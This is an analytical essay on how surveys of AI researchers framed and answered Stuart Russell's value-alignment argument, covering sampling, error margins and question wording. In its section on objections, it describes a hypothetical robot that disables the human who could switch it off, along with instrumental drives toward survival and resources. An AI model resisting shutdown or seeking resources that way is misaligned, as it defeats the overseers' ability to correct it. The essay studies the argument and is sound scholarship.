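# How surveys of machine-learning researchers have framed and answered the value-alignment question

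## The surveys and whom they asked

The value alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's objective match what people want, including what they failed to state. Engineers usually give a machine-learning system its objective as a number to raise or lower, such as a game score or an error rate. The number stands in for what they want from the system and can leave things out.

Suppose engineers tell route-planning software to minimize driving time. On a busy afternoon, the quickest way across town may be a narrow street past a primary school, and the software will send several hundred cars that way to save each driver forty seconds. The software hasn't malfunctioned. The engineers care about quiet streets and children crossing the road, but they included neither in the objective. A misspecified objective is a stated goal or reward that omits or misstates something its authors care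 about.

A route planner that lacks a penalty for small streets is easy to fix, because residents complain and the engineers add one. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers how seriously they take the same kind of fault in a far more capable system, which could do great damage before anybody noticed the omission, or could interfere with the repair.

### Why anyone counted opinions

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described a split between people who expected very capable machines within a few decades, with serious risks, and people who ignored the matter or regarded it as science fiction. To find out what experts thought, they sent a short questionnaire to four groups of them in 2012 and 2013, asking when such machines would arrive and what risks they would bring.

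A few years later, the impression had spread that worry about AI had become mainstream among AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, doubted that anyone could tell whether this was true. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that public statements might come from a loud minority or from the visible part of a much larger, quieter group. Only a survey sent to researchers regardless of whether they had spoken up could distinguish between the two.

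In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about a threat to human existence. She argues that if this were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. A survey can test fairly directly whether researchers are worried. It is much weaker evidence about whether the worried researchers are right, since being good at building AI systems doesn't prove that someone is good at forecasting their effects on the world. Grace concedes this and treats the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues that policy already rests on somebody's guesses about the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than a few unstated ones.

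In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings they thought most important. Thirteen said people underestimate how far off human-level general AI is at the current rate of progress, and eleven named the idea that AI will control humans or come into conflict with them.

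### The main surveys

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which the people it invites are chosen, and its response rate is the share of those people who answered. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who didn't answer hold different opinions from those who did. This distortion is called non-response bias.

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. Grace and John Salvatier ran the first round in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and the five published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Further rounds followed in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

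Four ESPAI questions bear most directly on value alignment. Three of them, the Russell items, follow a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on what goes wrong when a capable system's objective leaves out something people value. Respondents say whether the passage points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. The fourth, the safety-priority item, does not mention Russell and asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research relative to how much it does now.

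ESPAI draws its sample from authors who have published at leading venues. Up to 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two venues, which in 2022 were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. It then ran a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 addresses, offering payment to one group and nothing to the other. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

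The wider frame makes the years harder to compare, because a shift between 2022 and 2023 could mean that researchers changed their minds or that the survey reached different researchers. AI Impacts reports that the larger pool gave similar answers on existential risk, which is some reassurance, though not for every question. The wording has stayed nearly constant, but by 2023 the safety-priority item's examples of safety research included work on bias in AI models, which the 2016 list lacked.

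*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The team removed 23 percent of the 2,052 responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' website gives that description to the 2024 round.

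Other groups chose whom to invite differently. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues. Their safety question resembles ESPAI's, but their definition of AI safety is broader and includes making systems more robust and more trustworthy as well as making them follow their operator's intentions. A researcher could therefore want more AI safety without having the value alignment problem in mind.

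The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 went to researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Polls in 2021 and 2024 went to alignment researchers, who mainly work on making advanced AI systems pursue intended goals. These researchers know the argument well, but many chose the work because the argument had already persuaded them, so their answers cannot represent the opinion of the wider field.

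| Survey | Year fielded | Sampling frame, invitations and answers | Items that bear on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two venues; 352 answered, a response rate somewhat above the 15% of 2023 | Russell items; safety-priority item |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Priority of AI safety relative to today |
| Polls of alignment researchers | 2021 and 2024 | People who work on alignment | Views on the risk and on work to reduce it |
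| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 738 answered | Russell items; safety-priority item |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Researchers in natural-language processing | Statements about advanced AI to accept or reject |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022; 20,066 emailed, 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 answered (15%) | Russell items; safety-priority item; concern about eleven scenarios |
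| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023; 19,874 invited, 2,052 answered (10%), 1,580 analyzed | Safety-priority item; concern about powerful AI with badly set goals |

The 15 percent response rate for 2023 is a share of the 18,459 addresses that worked. As a share of all 20,066 emails, it would be 14 percent. The rate counts anyone who answered at least one question, although AI Impacts found that 95 percent of those people reached the end.

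The sampling frame also has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2016. Publishing at a top venue is a reasonable test of being an active researcher, but it misses people whose employers keep their work private. Portfolio reports that the 2024 authors think researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at these venues.

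A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had more than 4,000 respondents, at a response rate that AI Impacts gives as 4 percent. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the survey's findings as a corrective to media hype, reporting that only 3 percent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That figure counts people who put this worry ahead of all others. In the Russell items, respondents judge a single problem. They can call it very important and still worry more about misinformation or jobs, so the two results are compatible but not interchangeable.

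### Why so few people answered each question

A total such as 2,778 is the number of people who took part in ESPAI. Usually far fewer answered a particular question, and readers have sometimes taken this to mean that respondents skipped the questions about risk.

AI Impacts has more questions than it can reasonably put to one person, so it shows most of them to a random subset of between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. At each stage, the survey randomly selects which question or version of a question a person sees next. Few people skip the questions they see. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 an average of 96 percent of those shown an ordinary question answered it, and 90 percent answered even the most-skipped question.

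For the Russell items in 2023, this left 1,322 answers on importance, 1,321 on the value of working on the problem today and 1,274 on difficulty. The safety-priority item received 1,329 answers. A question on the overall impact of advanced AI, which went to nearly everyone, received 2,704, while one on whether AI could set off a runaway acceleration in technology received 299.

Because chance picks the subset, its members should resemble the other respondents, apart from the luck of the draw. The usual formula for that luck is a 95 percent margin of error of

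1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share giving some answer and n is the number of people answering. For a share near one half, 1,322 answers give a margin of just under 3 percentage points either way. With 299 answers the margin is nearly 6 points. The random split therefore costs the Russell items rather little precision in 2023, since even all 2,778 respondents would have left a margin of about 2 points.

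The first round was much smaller, with 352 respondents in total, and AI Impacts lists between 59 and 71 answers for each of five questions about what drives progress in AI. At that size the margin of error is around 12 points, so a modest change from 2016 to a later year may be noise. The formula also accounts only for random selection among people who took part, not for any difference between them and the people who ignored the invitation.

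### High-level machine intelligence and the effect of a question's form

Several ESPAI questions ask respondents to imagine high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Müller and Bostrom had used the same term, but AI Impacts changed the definition for 2016, partly because it feared that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance.

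The surveys link HLMI to alignment through the item on overall impact. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They do not specify how a bad outcome would come about, so they could have in mind a misspecified objective, a war, or a dictator with better tools.

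AI Impacts found an early example of a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than by its content, in its questions about when HLMI will arrive. In 2016 it asked some respondents for the number of years until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing, and the median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the chance that HLMI would exist in 40 years, and the median answer was 30 percent, when it should have been about 50 percent if the framing made no difference.

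AI Impacts found a larger gap when it asked about jobs instead of tasks. Full automation of labor, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, should come no later than HLMI, since occupations are made up of tasks, but respondents put it much later. According to AI Impacts, the combined forecasts in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that the authors still could not explain the gap, though differences in definition may account for part of it.

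AI Impacts responded by keeping the alternative wordings in every later round, so readers can see how much the answers change with the wording. It also asked the 2023 question about human extinction in three versions. The Russell items did not test for wording effects. In both 2016 and 2023, everyone who rated the problem first read the same passage and then answered the same three identically worded questions.

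## What the Russell passage claims

The Russell passage is fewer than 200 words long. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it in 2014 as part of a longer comment on the website Edge. AI Impacts shortened the comment for its survey, and some of what it left out is relevant to how respondents may have understood the question.

### From a website comment to a survey question

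Russell was replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that the mythology around AI does more harm than the algorithms, and that fear of machines taking over distracts people from practical problems. The title of Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

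Russell wrote that nobody needed to prove AI would end badly, only to argue convincingly that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. The survey omitted this standard, although it introduced the passage cautiously, as "an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk" (AI Impacts, *2016 ESPAI questions printout*). The table compares Russell's comment with what respondents read.

| What Russell wrote in 2014 | Did respondents read it? |
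|---|---|
| The main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions | Yes, with "with highly advanced AI" added in brackets |
| The human designer presumably specifies the utility function | No; an ellipsis marks the gap |
| The utility function may not match human values | Yes |
| Capable systems will seek survival and resources in order to succeed at their tasks | Yes |
| An optimizer often sets the variables outside its objective to extreme values | Yes |
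| A highly capable system connected to the internet and most infrastructure can have an irreversible impact on humanity | No |
| People will need to solve the value alignment problem even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around humans | No |
| There is cause for optimism if the field treats the problem as an intrinsic part of AI | No |

Russell thought the problem applied to fairly simple systems as well as very capable ones. The survey version mentions only highly advanced AI, which makes the problem sound more distant. This could lower the answers to the second Russell item, on the value of working on the problem today, because respondents may not think of household robots or news feeds. Everyone read the shortened passage, so nobody knows whether the longer text would have changed the answers.

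The survey version also gives less information about the stakes. Russell went on to describe an irreversible impact on humanity, while the survey passage ends with a "highly undesirable" solution and a comparison with three old stories. Respondents had to decide for themselves how bad "undesirable" might be.

### The three premises

The argument starts from a definition of a good decision. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To rate an action, a system multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

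expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome).

In Russell's sense, a high-quality decision is one with high expected utility, so its quality depends on the utility function. If that function scores a harmful outcome highly, a system that makes better decisions will reach that outcome more reliably, whether or not it is conscious or wishes anybody harm.

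The first premise is that the system's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values, which Russell considers very hard to pin down. The words "may" and "perfectly" make this a modest claim. Few engineers would claim to have ever written down everything their users care about. In this premise, Russell doesn't say how large the mismatch will be or how much damage it will do.

The second premise is much stronger: any sufficiently capable system "will prefer" to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it succeed at its task. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. They use "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different final goals would share many of the same instrumental goals.

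The third premise is that a system that can affect n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

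### A worked example

Suppose planning software has ten acres to divide between crops and woodland. Let x be the acres of crops and y the acres of woodland, so x + y = 10. The software's objective counts only x. The people who live there want some of both, and x × y measures how satisfied they are.

| Crops (x) | Woodland (y) | Score on the software's objective (x) | Value to people (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
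| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The even split is best for people, with a value of 25. The software chooses ten acres of crops and no woodland, which scores highest on its objective but has a value of 0 for people.

The rows in between suggest why a more capable system might be more dangerous with the same objective. If weak software starts at two acres of crops and reaches only five, its score and the value to people rise together, and its engineers have no reason to suspect the objective. Past five acres, every gain in the score makes people worse off, and stronger software gets further past that point.

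Adding woodland to the objective doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the objective is x + 0.5y, each acre still adds more to it as crops, so the software again plants crops on all ten. If the engineers overcorrect and use x + 2y, it plants only woodland, and the value to people is again 0. A minimum works better here. If the software must leave at least three acres of woodland, it will choose seven acres of crops and three of woodland, for a value of 21. The engineers can set such a minimum only if they know that people care about woodland.

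All of this depends on crops and woodland sharing a ten-acre limit. Suppose instead that x and y can each be anything from 0 to 10, and that neither affects the other. The software still sets x to 10, but its objective doesn't favor any value of y. If there were five acres of woodland before, there may well be five afterwards, in which case the value to people is 50. An objective that omits a variable doesn't favor any value of it unless something links that variable to what the objective counts. The link can be a limited resource they share or a side effect, such as pollution from a factory.

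Russell does not mention this condition in the passage. He even calls the omitted variables "unconstrained", apparently meaning that the objective puts no limit on them. The condition could follow from the second premise, because a system that keeps acquiring resources will eventually compete for the land, energy and money that people need for other things. Everyday software often meets the condition without that premise. The route planner, for example, fills a quiet street with cars whether or not it acts to preserve itself. Someone can therefore accept the third premise for ordinary software and reject the second, but would need the second, or something like it, to conclude that humanity is in danger.

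### Objections and replies

In 2019, Russell defended the argument in a public Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The thread began when Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate and so overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi also joined the debate.

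#### Would anyone build in the wrong objective?

LeCun's main objection to the first premise was that competent engineers would not give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He thought people would have to be unbelievably stupid to do so, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new terms to the objective later. Rossi also asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values, although she considered value alignment an open research challenge.

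Russell replied that companies do so all the time, citing social media software that maximizes clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell thought this settled the matter, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun thought it unremarkable that a company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

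They disagreed less about the first premise than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that good objectives are hard to design and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He expected people to be able to correct their mistakes before these threatened humanity's existence, but Russell was far less sure. The Facebook case partly supports each of them, because the company chose a bad objective but was able to replace it. Bengio worried that correcting mistakes would get harder with more powerful systems, which could do more damage and leave people less time to react.

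Another objection is that human values may not fit into a utility function at all. People disagree with one another, and some philosophers argue that even one person's options can be impossible to rank on a single scale. If they are right, no utility function could match human values perfectly, so the first premise would be true. The objection counts more against trying to solve the problem by finding the right function. Russell said in the 2019 thread that there was no hope of working out that function in advance and putting it into the machine.

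#### Would a capable system protect itself?

Russell defended the second premise with a toy model of a robot that fetches coffee. The model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, with small probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

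The robot succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice whenever p is greater than zero, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death or a wish for power.

Zador objected that attacking humans is risky, since they may retaliate. If we add this risk to the model as a probability r of failure after pressing the button, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − r when it presses, so pressing helps only when r is smaller than p. LeCun's safeguards work in a similar way. If the coffee is worth 1 and the objective subtracts a penalty h for switching off a human, pressing raises the robot's expected score only when h is smaller than p, so a large enough penalty stops the robot from pressing.

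These objections weaken the second premise as the survey words it. The toy model shows that a system can have a reason to protect itself without anyone giving it one, but not that every capable system will act on that reason, because a risk or a penalty can outweigh it. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave humans unharmed. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

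LeCun further pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a task with a clear end, but not of a goal like making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that opened the discussion. He also proposed building specialized machines to defeat any that went wrong. Bengio, summing up what he took to be Russell's worry, noted that these machines would carry weapons and might themselves have badly matched objectives.

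#### Does the argument describe real systems?

LeCun also questioned whether AI systems optimize anything once they are in use. Russell had written that the argument applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, and that the issue was what would happen if the field kept building more capable systems of this kind. LeCun answered that essentially none of the systems of 2019 were autonomous. In his account, engineers trained them in advance to optimize an objective, and the finished systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. This is a fair reason to doubt that the passage described the systems he knew, but it would not apply to a system that plans toward an objective while running.

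On the third premise, Russell compared omitted variables to what economists call externalities, the costs that a business imposes on others and leaves out of its own accounts. LeCun thought this made the problem one for law, economics and public policy, with nothing to do with AI in particular. Russell agreed that governments can measure and tax pollution. He thought it would be much harder to put a price on software that changes what people believe and want, and he preferred systems that leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear.

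The thread did not resolve these disagreements. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the value alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk to tolerate, and better evidence about AI would not end it. A reader who often agreed with Russell and Bengio still thought, in a later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that the exchange was muddled enough to confuse a newcomer.

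### Misuse and wrongly learned goals

Two other dangers resemble the one in the passage. The first is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Lanier asked readers to imagine teenagers or terrorists sending out cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones to kill people at random, and then to imagine an AI system doing the same. He argued that the difference hardly matters, because the real problem is the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world.

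Lanier is right that controlling the drones would help in both cases, but the difference between the cases matters for other remedies. Better objectives would not prevent misuse, since a terrorist could use a drone whose objective perfectly matched its owner's wishes. In Russell's argument, the people who set the objective get a result they did not want. His sentence about the internet and infrastructure, which respondents did not see, also partly answers Lanier, because a connected system already has many ways to act on the world.

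The passage could still be read as partly covering misuse. Its first premise compares the utility function with the values of the human race, and the utility function of a system that faithfully serves a dictator would not match those values. The line about getting what you ask for suggests a narrower problem, in which a system fails the person who gave it instructions. In the 2019 debate, Bengio applied the term "value alignment problem" broadly, to include powerful people and companies whose interests conflict with the common good.

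The second danger is that a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch coffee and reward it only when it brings some back. During training, the coffee pot always stands next to a window. The robot may learn to go to the window instead of looking for the pot, and it will still earn the full reward until someone moves the pot. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Fixing the reward would not help, because the engineers already rewarded what they wanted.

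Russell's original comment is about a different fault, one in a utility function that the human designer presumably specifies. The survey dropped the clause about the designer, so "the utility function" in the passage could also mean whatever goal a system has after training. A respondent in 2023 who knew about wrongly learned goals could easily have read it that way. The Russell items do not distinguish between these readings, so two people could give the same answer while thinking of faults that need quite different repairs.

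### What a "yes" leaves open

The first Russell item reads, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" According to AI Impacts, respondents could answer that it was not a real problem, not an important problem, moderately important, very important, or among the most important problems in the field. They could not indicate which premises they accepted.

A researcher who designs recommendation software might accept the first premise, because she has seen what happens when software maximizes clicks, but think that a machine protecting its own existence is science fiction. She can still answer that the argument "points at" a very important problem. A colleague who accepts all three premises and fears human extinction can give the same answer. Someone who shares LeCun's views might agree that objectives are hard to get right, expect engineers to correct mistakes in them, and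 answer that the problem is not important.

The ratings alone do not show how respondents interpreted the question, although the 2016 questionnaire included an optional box for comments on this. The survey presented the argument without any of the objections to it. A reader can infer from a "yes" that the respondent saw an important problem somewhere in the argument, but not how likely the respondent thought a disaster was.

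It also does not mean that the respondent agreed with Russell's solution. In the 2019 thread, Russell proposed that systems should be uncertain about their objectives and therefore cautious about actions that might do harm. According to Air Mail's *the view from here*, he has argued since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would reduce the risk from AI. None of the Russell items covers such a change.

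The second and third items refer to "this problem", so the same uncertainty applies to them. The passage describes both the difficulty of writing a good objective and the difficulty of stopping a powerful machine from defending itself, and a respondent thinking of the first may rate the problem differently from one thinking of the second.

### The change of name

AI Impacts used the heading "Stuart Russell's problem" on its 2016 results page and titled its reference page *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. The reference page reproduces the survey's abridgement and summarizes the risk as coming from AI that makes high-quality decisions but may not share human values perfectly. This summary leaves out the premise about survival and resources.

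*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 results differently in its two versions. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues called the subject "the alignment problem" and reported that a majority of respondents considered it at least very important. In the October 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described the same answers as views on Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI, though their comparison with 2016 still mentions the increased importance of solving "AI safety and alignment problems".

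The journal's label is closer to what respondents read. The word "aligned" appears once in the passage, but "the alignment problem" appears neither there nor in the three questions. By 2023, many researchers would have had their own idea of what that term covered, and some would have included misuse or wrongly learned goals. The preprint's label makes it look as though respondents rated everything the term can cover.

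The main text of both versions quotes only one line from the passage, the one about getting what you ask for. This line captures the idea of a misspecified objective well, but readers can't tell from it that respondents had also read a much more disputed claim about machines seeking survival and resources.

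## How important and how hard researchers say the problem is

After reading the Russell passage, respondents answered "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Two questions later, they answered "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" Each question had five possible answers.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
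|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| People answering | about 170 (estimate) | about 260 (estimate) | 1,322 |

| How hard is it compared to other problems in AI? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
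|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| As hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| People answering | about 170 (estimate) | about 260 (estimate) | 1,274 |

The 2016 shares come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2022 shares from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the 2023 shares from AI Impacts' results page for that year. The 2016 difficulty column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

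The 2016 paper shortens the fourth importance answer to "an important problem", but AI Impacts' copy of the question shows that the full wording was "a very important problem". Someone who read only the paper would therefore think the 34 percent who chose this answer considered the problem less important than they did.

In 2016 the median respondent called the problem moderately important and as hard as other problems in AI. In 2022 and 2023 the median respondent called it very important and harder than other problems.

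### Which changes are larger than sampling error

The published tables for 2016 and 2022 give the percentage of respondents who chose each answer, but not how many people answered. Grace and colleagues report 167 answers to the safety-priority item in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. In 2023 the Russell items received almost as many answers as the safety-priority item, so the earlier safety-priority counts are a reasonable estimate of how many people answered the Russell items in those years, if AI Impacts divided its respondents among the questions in much the same way each time.

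The 2016 table gives a clue to the real number of respondents. It shows that 1.4 percent thought the problem "much more valuable" to work on today, which could be two people out of about 140 or one out of about 70. If there were only about 70 respondents, the 2016 results would be considerably less reliable.

With 167 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points. With 263 answers the margin is 6 points. A change between two rounds carries the sampling error of both, so its 95 percent margin is

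1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two rounds and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people answering. For example, 39 percent called the problem at least very important in 2016 and 58 percent did so in 2022. The margin on that change is 9.5 points, and the rise of 19 points is twice as large.

| Answers combined | Change 2016–2022 (margin) | Change 2022–2023 (margin) |
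|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important | +19 (9.5) | −4 (6.5) |
| Among the most important only | +16 (5.9) | −8 (5.2) |
| Not a real problem, or not important | −12 (8.4) | −4 (5.0) |
| Harder or much harder | +24 (9.3) | 0 (6.6) |
| Much harder only | +16 (7.0) | −5 (5.8) |

Every change between 2016 and 2022 in this table is larger than its margin of error. That would still be true with only 70 answers in 2016, although the fall in the share of researchers dismissing the problem would barely exceed its margin.

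Between 2022 and 2023, the only change in the table that exceeds its margin of error is the fall in the top importance answer, from 21 to 13 percent. The share choosing "moderately important" rose by 8 points, which also exceeds its margin of 5.7. The fall in the top answer is less certain than the earlier changes, because it would be within the margin if fewer than about 105 people had answered in 2022.

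### What could have caused the changes

News coverage of AI risk after ChatGPT's release cannot explain why researchers raised their ratings in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts collected those answers between June and August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The 2023 round came after ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, but the share calling the problem at least very important did not rise.

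The 2023 survey recruited from six venues instead of two, which may also have affected the ratings. Grace and colleagues' table comparing authors at the old and new venues covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, so it can't show whether those at the new venues were less likely to choose the top importance answer.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on the same two conferences, which had grown a great deal in between. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors for the first survey and about 4,271 for the second, even after setting aside half of the authors for another survey. Many people in the 2022 pool would have been new to these conferences. If the newcomers took the problem more seriously than the 2015 authors did, the ratings would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

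Asking the same researchers twice can separate these explanations because it can show whether individuals changed their views, which the totals in the tables above cannot. In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its first survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and gave them the questions they had seen before.

### Three meanings of "important"

Neither the question nor the passage defines "important", and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

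When people call a problem important, they most often mean that the stakes are large. Someone who has never studied medicine can call cancer an important problem because so many lives depend on it. In this sense, the value alignment problem is important if getting it wrong would do great harm.

Scientists also call a problem important when solving it would change how they understand many other questions in their field. A researcher who has repeatedly watched the game-playing systems she trains exploit badly written rewards might consider objectives a central topic in machine learning without expecting them to cause a catastrophe.

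The third meaning of "important" is that somebody has a promising way to attack the problem. A researcher might believe that a highly capable machine with the wrong objective could kill everyone, but that such a machine is a century away and nobody can usefully study it yet. He would consider the problem extremely important because of its stakes, but not at all important as something to work on.

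*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, an online commentary on the results, includes both the first and third meanings. It treats any rating below "among the most important problems in the field" as "crazy", which makes sense if importance depends on the stakes. It also includes the rival view that a problem is important because people have "a reasonable attack" on it, whatever its consequences. Someone who holds that view could give alignment a low rating while agreeing about the danger.

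The answer options don't all measure the same thing. "Not a real problem" is about whether the problem exists, while "among the most important problems in the field" ranks it against other problems in AI, which better reflects how central it is to the field than how much is at stake. A respondent who fears a disaster might choose only "very important" because she sees it as a problem for governments, or because she can name several problems that more of her colleagues need solved. There are also three "yes" answers and only two "no" answers, which may affect the totals.

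AI Impacts tested its questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. This is a good way to catch questions that people badly misunderstand, but it would not ensure that thousands of later respondents interpret an ordinary word the same way.

Answers to the next question hint at which meaning respondents had in mind. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem at least very important, but only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The two figures would probably have been closer if most respondents had taken "important" to mean that researchers have a good way to attack the problem. This evidence is weak because the question about value asks for a comparison, while most of the answers to the importance question don't involve one.

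### Two meanings of "hard"

A problem can be hard because a solution needs ideas that nobody has had yet, or because people are unlikely to finish in time. In the late 1990s, for example, programmers had to find and correct two-digit years in a huge amount of old software before January 2000. Most of them understood the fix, but the amount of work and the deadline made it difficult.

The deadline for solving value alignment would be the arrival of systems so capable that people could not undo the damage from a misspecified objective. If a solution needs thirty years of research and those systems are forty-five years away, researchers have time to spare. But the problem will probably still be unsolved when the systems arrive if they are only twenty years away, even though solving it takes no more insight.

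Changes in respondents' forecasts allow a rough test of which meaning they used. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was by 2061 in the first round, by 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third.

| Round | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Share calling the problem harder or much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 33% |
| 2022 | 38 | 57% |
| 2023 | 24 | 57% |

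The timing of the rise fits "hard" meaning intellectually deep better than "hard" meaning unlikely to be solved in time. If respondents had been thinking mainly of a deadline, the share should have risen most between 2022 and 2023, when the time remaining shrank by fourteen years. But the share stayed the same over that period. The large rise came earlier, while the time remaining shrank by only seven years, mostly because time had passed between the surveys.

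The test has weaknesses, because the wider pool of respondents in 2023 could have hidden a rise, and a respondent might expect dangerous systems well before or well after HLMI. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the 57 percent, since someone can think a problem is harder than most others in AI and be fairly confident that researchers will solve it before it does serious harm.

The question also has respondents compare value alignment with other problems in AI, so their answers depend on how hard they think those other problems are. If the other problems came to seem easier after 2016, a respondent whose view of value alignment had not changed would still find it harder by comparison.

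The forecasts give little support to the explanation that respondents thought the rest of AI had become easier. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks that the 2016 survey had also covered, and for 15 of them the later survey's respondents predicted a later date than the 2016 respondents had.

In 2023, 13 percent of respondents called the problem easier or much easier than other problems. They might think ordinary testing will expose a bad objective long before anyone relies on the system.

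The difficulty question has no answer that suits people who had just answered "not a real problem". Some of them may have chosen "much easier" and others may have skipped the question. In 2023, 48 fewer people answered it than answered the importance question, which is consistent with some skipping.

### Are these the same people?

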